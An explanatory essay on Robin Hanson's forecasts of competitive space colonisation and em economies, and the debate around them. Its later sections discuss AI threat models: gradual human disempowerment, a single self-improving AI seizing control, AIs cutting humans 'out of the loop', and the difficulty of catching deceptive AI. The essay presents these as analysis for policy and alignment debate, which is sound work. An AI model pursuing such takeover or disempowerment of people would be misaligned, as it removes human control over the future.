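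Colonists who care about something other than speed could also race as hard as anyone until they ran out of new places to reach, and only then build the society they wanted. Their seeds would have to carry instructions for doing this, but these might add almost nothing to a seed's weight. If the extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Even that gap would eventually decide the race if it went on forever, but it has an end because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach.

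This plan works only if the instructions survive the journey. Digital records make that plausible, because a seed can carry several copies of its instructions and repair any that are corrupted. The colonists' founders would also have to want something beyond expansion and have the foresight to plan for it. If they did, selection would produce the ruthless behaviour Hanson describes while the race lasted, but it would not determine what the colonists did afterwards.

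### How many generations would there be?

The model assumes that colonists move outwards in short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that colonists could skip most of these hops, because a coasting probe needs more time but little more energy to reach a distant galaxy than a near one. They calculate that about six hours of the sun's output could launch fusion-powered probes to all of the roughly 760 million galaxies reachable at 80 percent of the speed of light. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine able to copy itself. With 500-ton machines, the launches would take 11,400 years of the sun's output, which is still short on a cosmic scale. On arrival, each machine would build more probes and send them to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

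Two or three generations give selection very little opportunity to change values compared with the 3,300 in the worked example, which is a serious problem for Hanson's argument. Their calculation shows that long jumps are possible, but not that they would win a race. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, examined competition directly and found that stopping can help a group arrive sooner. In one of his examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. A rival with the other 20 percent would need 361 years if it left at once, but can arrive in 214 if it first collects resources from nearby stars. A few early stops like this would add some generations, but far fewer than thousands.

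### How much would a race burn?

Hanson doesn't estimate in either text what share of all resources the race would consume, and comparing it to a wildfire can make the answer seem more certain than it is. A colony might use up everything it can exploit quickly while most of its star's energy remains.

The cost of speed is central here. Sandberg considers a group that turns a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is

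*v* = *c* √(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. With *f* at 0.1, the probes travel at 99.5 percent of the speed of light. Reducing *f* to 0.01 raises that to 99.995 percent, but leaves a tenth as many probes and gets them across 100,000 light-years only about 500 years sooner. That seems a poor bargain, unless a rival would otherwise arrive in those 500 years and claim the star.

Physics limits this kind of bidding. Gas between the stars would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre wide, travelling at about 99.7 percent of the speed of light, to the melting point of iron. Better shapes and shielding would allow higher speeds, but Sandberg still expects a limit. Once probes reached it, rivals could compete only by sending more of them, which he compares to buying lottery tickets.

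How far they would go depends on what an extra probe buys. Suppose two rivals each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one of equal value, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. If one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Each side does best, given what the other does, by spending 0.25, which is half of what it owns. They still split the new galaxy equally, as they could have done without spending anything. But if a few fast probes are enough to claim a galaxy, extra spending gains little and the waste is small.

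Sandberg concludes that the resources needed for speed are very small compared with those in the space a civilisation could reach, and that large-scale settlement need not waste much. He makes an exception for rivals who gamble on huge numbers of probes, and warns that bad rules or early conflicts could still cause enormous losses. Resources may be far more useful if their owners save them for the distant future, so a race that made everyone use them early could be very wasteful even if the probes used few resources. Heavy waste is therefore possible, but much less certain than Hanson's title suggests.

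### Later waves and coordination

Hanson said that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis was that it left out slower waves. Colonists with quite different values might follow the first wave and live on resources it had left behind because they grew too slowly. A wave moving at 79 percent of the first one's speed from the same starting point would cover about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). He thought it might be reasonable to ignore later waves if they were much slower than that. In the worked example, a lineage that kept half of its resources would travel at 82 percent of the front's speed, so it would be too fast to ignore if it could live equally well on what the first wave left behind.

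Hanson had also not modelled cooperation between colonies. On a mailing list in 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that each cooperating region might race only at its borders and leave its interior largely untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to find out. By 2008 he allowed that an intense race might favour cooperation, with related colonists forming long "threads" that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Such threads would waste less but would still race against one another.

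Wider coordination would have to begin early. Hanson argued that while the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces could set out later and overrun any colonists who broke the rules. That advantage shrinks as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different values are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody behind them can reward or punish them effectively.

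## Who uses the label as a warning, who with approval, and could such a future be prevented?

Early coordination is worth the trouble only if uncontrolled competition would turn out badly, and writers on AI disagree about that. They also use "Hansonian" for different parts of the forecast. In January 2015, a reader commenting on *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, used "the standard Hansonian scenario" neutrally for a future that starts with human-level ems and has many independent powers. The reader thought AI research might soon end this multipolar phase. Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2016 *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, used the word admiringly for Hanson's way of thinking. In more recent discussions of AI, people also use it for Malthusian competition so intense that nobody has resources to spare for anything else, with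 or without ems. This last use concerns selected values, as do the gravest warnings, because selection might remove whatever makes life worth living, which poverty need not do.

### An economy with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom gave this warning in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and returned to it in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He described two ways competition could eliminate what people value while output kept rising.

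One possible loss is display. People may make art, tell jokes and throw parties partly to show that they are rich, healthy or clever. If an auditing firm could certify those qualities directly, anyone who gave up display could invest what they saved and grow faster. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* wondered why men don't already court women with an audited statement of their wealth and fitness. Others replied that the first man to try it would look strange, and that people tend to signal the same quality in several ways. These replies explain why display lasts among humans, but they apply less well to copied workers, because employers would have long records of how other copies of the same person had performed.

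The other is outsourcing. Suppose an em rents a program that plans better than its own mind, then one that handles language, then one that makes decisions. Each replacement makes the em more productive, and firms that refuse such replacements lose business. After enough of them there may be nothing conscious left, a result Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children. Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this depends on consciousness giving no help in economic competition. Nobody knows whether that is true. If consciousness is part of how minds solve hard problems, competition would preserve it, though perhaps not friendship or pleasure.

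Alexander's version in *Book Review* removes humans one role at a time from an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Robots replace its workers, banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and other automated companies buy the batteries. If every industry went the same way, mines would supply factories that built robots to dig more mines, and the economy would still appear to be growing.

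The same review contains a reason to doubt this. Alexander objects that Hanson often expects competition to push future people towards the best institutions. Similar reasoning led the engineer John Watkins to predict in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. A warning that competition will eventually remove everything inefficient, including us, relies on the same assumption. Wasteful habits can last for centuries when no one person can easily change them. Agents that copy themselves every month would go through many more rounds of selection that could remove such habits, so the warning is stronger for ems and AI than for human societies.

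### Losing control without ems

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a related worry that doesn't depend on ems, which they call gradual disempowerment. Governments, economies and cultures have mostly served people reasonably well, partly because they needed people to run them. AI that replaces people removes that need. For example, a state that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but one that taxes automated companies loses little by neglecting its people. Losses of influence in one area could also cause losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural changes affect politics and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence permanently.

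*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the point about culture one of the paper's best. Until now, a culture could not last if it left its members unable to work or feed themselves, which limited how cultures could evolve. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, a culture could spread even if it were ruinous for people.

In Hanson's account, humans lose their wages but live well on their investments, and competition presses hardest on the ems. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that humans would keep control of the laws and courts that protect those investments. Their scenario doesn't require subsistence wages or thousands of generations of selection, so it could arrive much sooner. It also doesn't require any AI to rebel. Some readers have objected that if the AIs are sentient and flourish, a world in which humans have little influence might still be good.

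### Hanson's moral defence

Hanson defends a crowded future on similar grounds. In *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* (2008), he argued that many poor lives can be well worth living. When a critic asked him to compare an em world with the present, he replied that it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, which sounded good to him. He has also suggested that critics who object to life at subsistence must think most people in history would have been better off never existing.

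Whether such a future would be good depends largely on whether more lives can make up for worse ones. Suppose ten billion humans each have a welfare of 100 and ten trillion ems each have a welfare of 1, where anything above zero is worth living. The humans' welfare comes to one trillion and the ems add ten trillion, so the total rises elevenfold while the average falls from 100 to about 1.1. Someone who cares only about the total should welcome the ems. Taken to its limit, this view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The total is also very sensitive to the ems' welfare. If each em had a welfare of −0.1 instead of 1, the total for humans and ems together would be zero.

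*Book Review* describes an arrangement that shows how hard this would be to judge. An em spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, yet 99.9 percent of the firm's ems are at work at any moment. These are pleasant lives if deletion is like forgetting a day, but if deletion is death, the firm kills a thousand people a day.

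Even Caplan, writing on Econlib, called the scenario "very bright" for biological humans, because they would enjoy immense prosperity. He thought Hanson frightened readers needlessly by saying that ordinary humans would be "sidelined" and earn nothing, and complained that only about 2 percent of the book covered their lives. But that prosperity lasts only if ems respect human property.

Hanson's other defence is that descendants have always differed from their ancestors. Human values have changed enormously, and he argues that reasoning was not the main cause, so future values would probably move away from ours even without AI. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve present values, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who fears a future in which nobody is left to value anything. Hanson's critics also doubt that AIs would share human values just because companies trained them to fit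 into a human economy.

### Should capitalism shape AI cultures?

In a recent post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that competition among AIs could cure cultural drift, the tendency of shared norms to change faster than selection can correct them. Most people oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life, but they seem readier to let it control AIs. If companies kept only the AI cultures that worked, they could restore the selection that human cultures have lost.

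Hanson thinks two attitudes could prevent such a future. People who love AIs too much might give them rights that shield them from the market, while people who fear them too much might require AI to be "aligned" by "slaving AI to human culture", which would stop more adaptive AI cultures from evolving. He hopes people will see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". Hanson therefore sees a common goal of AI safety research, keeping AI faithful to human values, as an obstacle.

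A reader of the post asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether". The reader also objected that Hanson was using "adaptive" for several different things: a culture spreading, its members having many children, and an AI earning enough that its owner runs more copies. Success in one can mean failure in another, as when rich capitalist countries have few children.

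Another reader replied that if human cultures are failing, an adaptive AI culture might be the only way for intelligence to survive in our part of the universe. The first reader answered that what helps each competitor can endanger them all. Nuclear weapons, for instance, make a nation safer from invasion but also raise the chance of a war that ends human life.

The objection defeats any claim that adaptive cultures are good because they are adaptive, but not the narrower argument that a culture that dies out can't preserve anything. That argument supports Hanson's proposal only if human civilisation would otherwise fail and the AI cultures would keep something people care about. Profit gives AI companies a reason to serve people while people are the customers, but people are no longer the customers in Alexander's automated economy.

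### Could one AI project end the competition?

Such a future would not arise if a single AI took control first. In 2008 Hanson debated that possibility on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest ability to overwhelming power before any rival could respond. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate innovations that competing teams would trade and copy, so no one project would outgrow the rest of the world.

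If Yudkowsky was right, the future would depend on the values of the first such AI, and selection among competitors would hardly begin. Alexander saw hope in this, writing in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that an AI far ahead of everyone else could permanently suppress competition, and so save us if it was on our side.

So far, events favour Hanson. Progress in AI has depended heavily on computing power, which a small team can't easily acquire in secret, and several companies offer competing models. But Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that does most of the work of improving AI. Once such AI exists, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it has until now.

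### Three barriers

Even without a runaway AI, competition might not decide everything. Assadi examines what could prevent an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties still chose it. The main historical example of an evolutionary outcome is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

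Assadi identifies three barriers. A world government could ban practices its leaders don't want, even if those practices bring military or economic advantage. States might form such a government voluntarily, or one state might conquer the others, perhaps after its economy had pulled far ahead of theirs.

Strong multilateral coordination would let separate states make and keep the same kind of ban, but states hide information and can break their promises. Copying would make cheating especially dangerous. If two countries agreed to cap their em populations and one secretly let its own double every month, it would have 1,024 times as many workers after ten months. Inspectors would have to find the cheating within weeks. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detection might help states coordinate, and advanced AI could help enforce rules.

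The third barrier is a strong defensive advantage. If defending territory were much easier than taking it, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked, though everyone outside might still multiply until they lived at subsistence.

If a future with none of these barriers were certain to be evolutionary, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least

(1 − *g*) × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *d*)

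where *g* is the chance of a world government, *m* the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and *d* the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. With chances of 50, 40 and 30 percent, the result is 21 percent. To bring it below 1 percent with three equal chances, each would have to be above 78 percent, so dismissing the danger requires a lot of confidence.

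The weak point is the assumption of certainty. Space colonists who raced as hard as anyone, but carried instructions for building the society they wanted afterwards, could keep their values without any of the three barriers. AI would make this easier. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, can protect stored information with error correction, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

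However, a barrier can come too late. If competition has already changed what the most powerful agents want, a world government they set up will choose a future by those altered values. The barrier might also not last. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

A more modest measure would make parents provide for their offspring out of their own wealth. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's argument that if new people or ems each receive resources from a common pool, selection for those who reproduce most will increase the population until resources run short. The measure would remove the incentive to reproduce at the pool's expense, but someone would have to enforce it, and democracy might make that difficult. A commenter noted that people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone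 to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. If copies can vote, a rich em could buy an election by paying for enough copies of itself. A society would need to decide who can vote before copying became cheap.

### The price of a power that can stop competition

Any authority strong enough to limit copying everywhere could also impose bad values everywhere. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that when one organisation holds ultimate power, people compete fiercely to control it, and the ruthless often win. Such an organisation would also be a single point of failure, and it might put less effort into catching deceptive AI than many independent groups would. Creating it could be dangerous, since a nuclear-armed rival might attack rather than submit.

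*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI policy today. It rejects any future in which AI or a small group of unelected people controls humanity, even if everyone is well off. It therefore warns about measures that give more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition among AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few, though it accepts some restrictions for safety.

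Assadi also acknowledges that trying to stop competition from eroding values could increase other risks. Technology that could keep good values from drifting would work equally well for a tyrant's values. Dictators die, and their successors have often changed course, but an AI built to enforce a dictator's wishes might do so indefinitely.

Whether these dangers are worth accepting depends on how soon selection would cause harm. Selection on a space frontier could take thousands of generations, leaving time to find something safer than a world government, provided people agree on rules before distant colonists are out of reach. The first rounds of copying ems or AIs could take only months. Several states could agree to limit copying and inspect large computing centres, which would address this nearer danger without giving one power control of everything else. Such an agreement would be easier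 to evade than a world government's rules, but mistakes in it would also be easier to correct.

### Hanson's doubts about choosing the future

Hanson argues that people overestimate their influence on large, distant events. In his view, they might make ems arrive a little sooner or make the transition more stable, but they can't choose between very different futures. He has also written that futurists have long dreamed of humanity coming together to decide its fate, and that most solutions to cultural drift would give humanity little of that control.

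Yet the solutions Hanson now finds most promising involve much deliberate steering. He wants people to learn how to manage cultures, adopt more competent forms of government and value adaptation more, which he considers the hardest part. He suggests futarchy, a form of government in which people agree on a measure of success and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. Since few people value their group's adaptive success for its own sake, he proposes more appealing targets, such as an earlier date for a million people to live in space.

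A government able to steer a culture towards adaptation could also steer it towards other goals. Futarchy would work with any measure that people could agree on and check, including one that rewarded high incomes or limits on copying. If Hanson's reforms succeeded, they would weaken his claim that people can't choose between very different futures.
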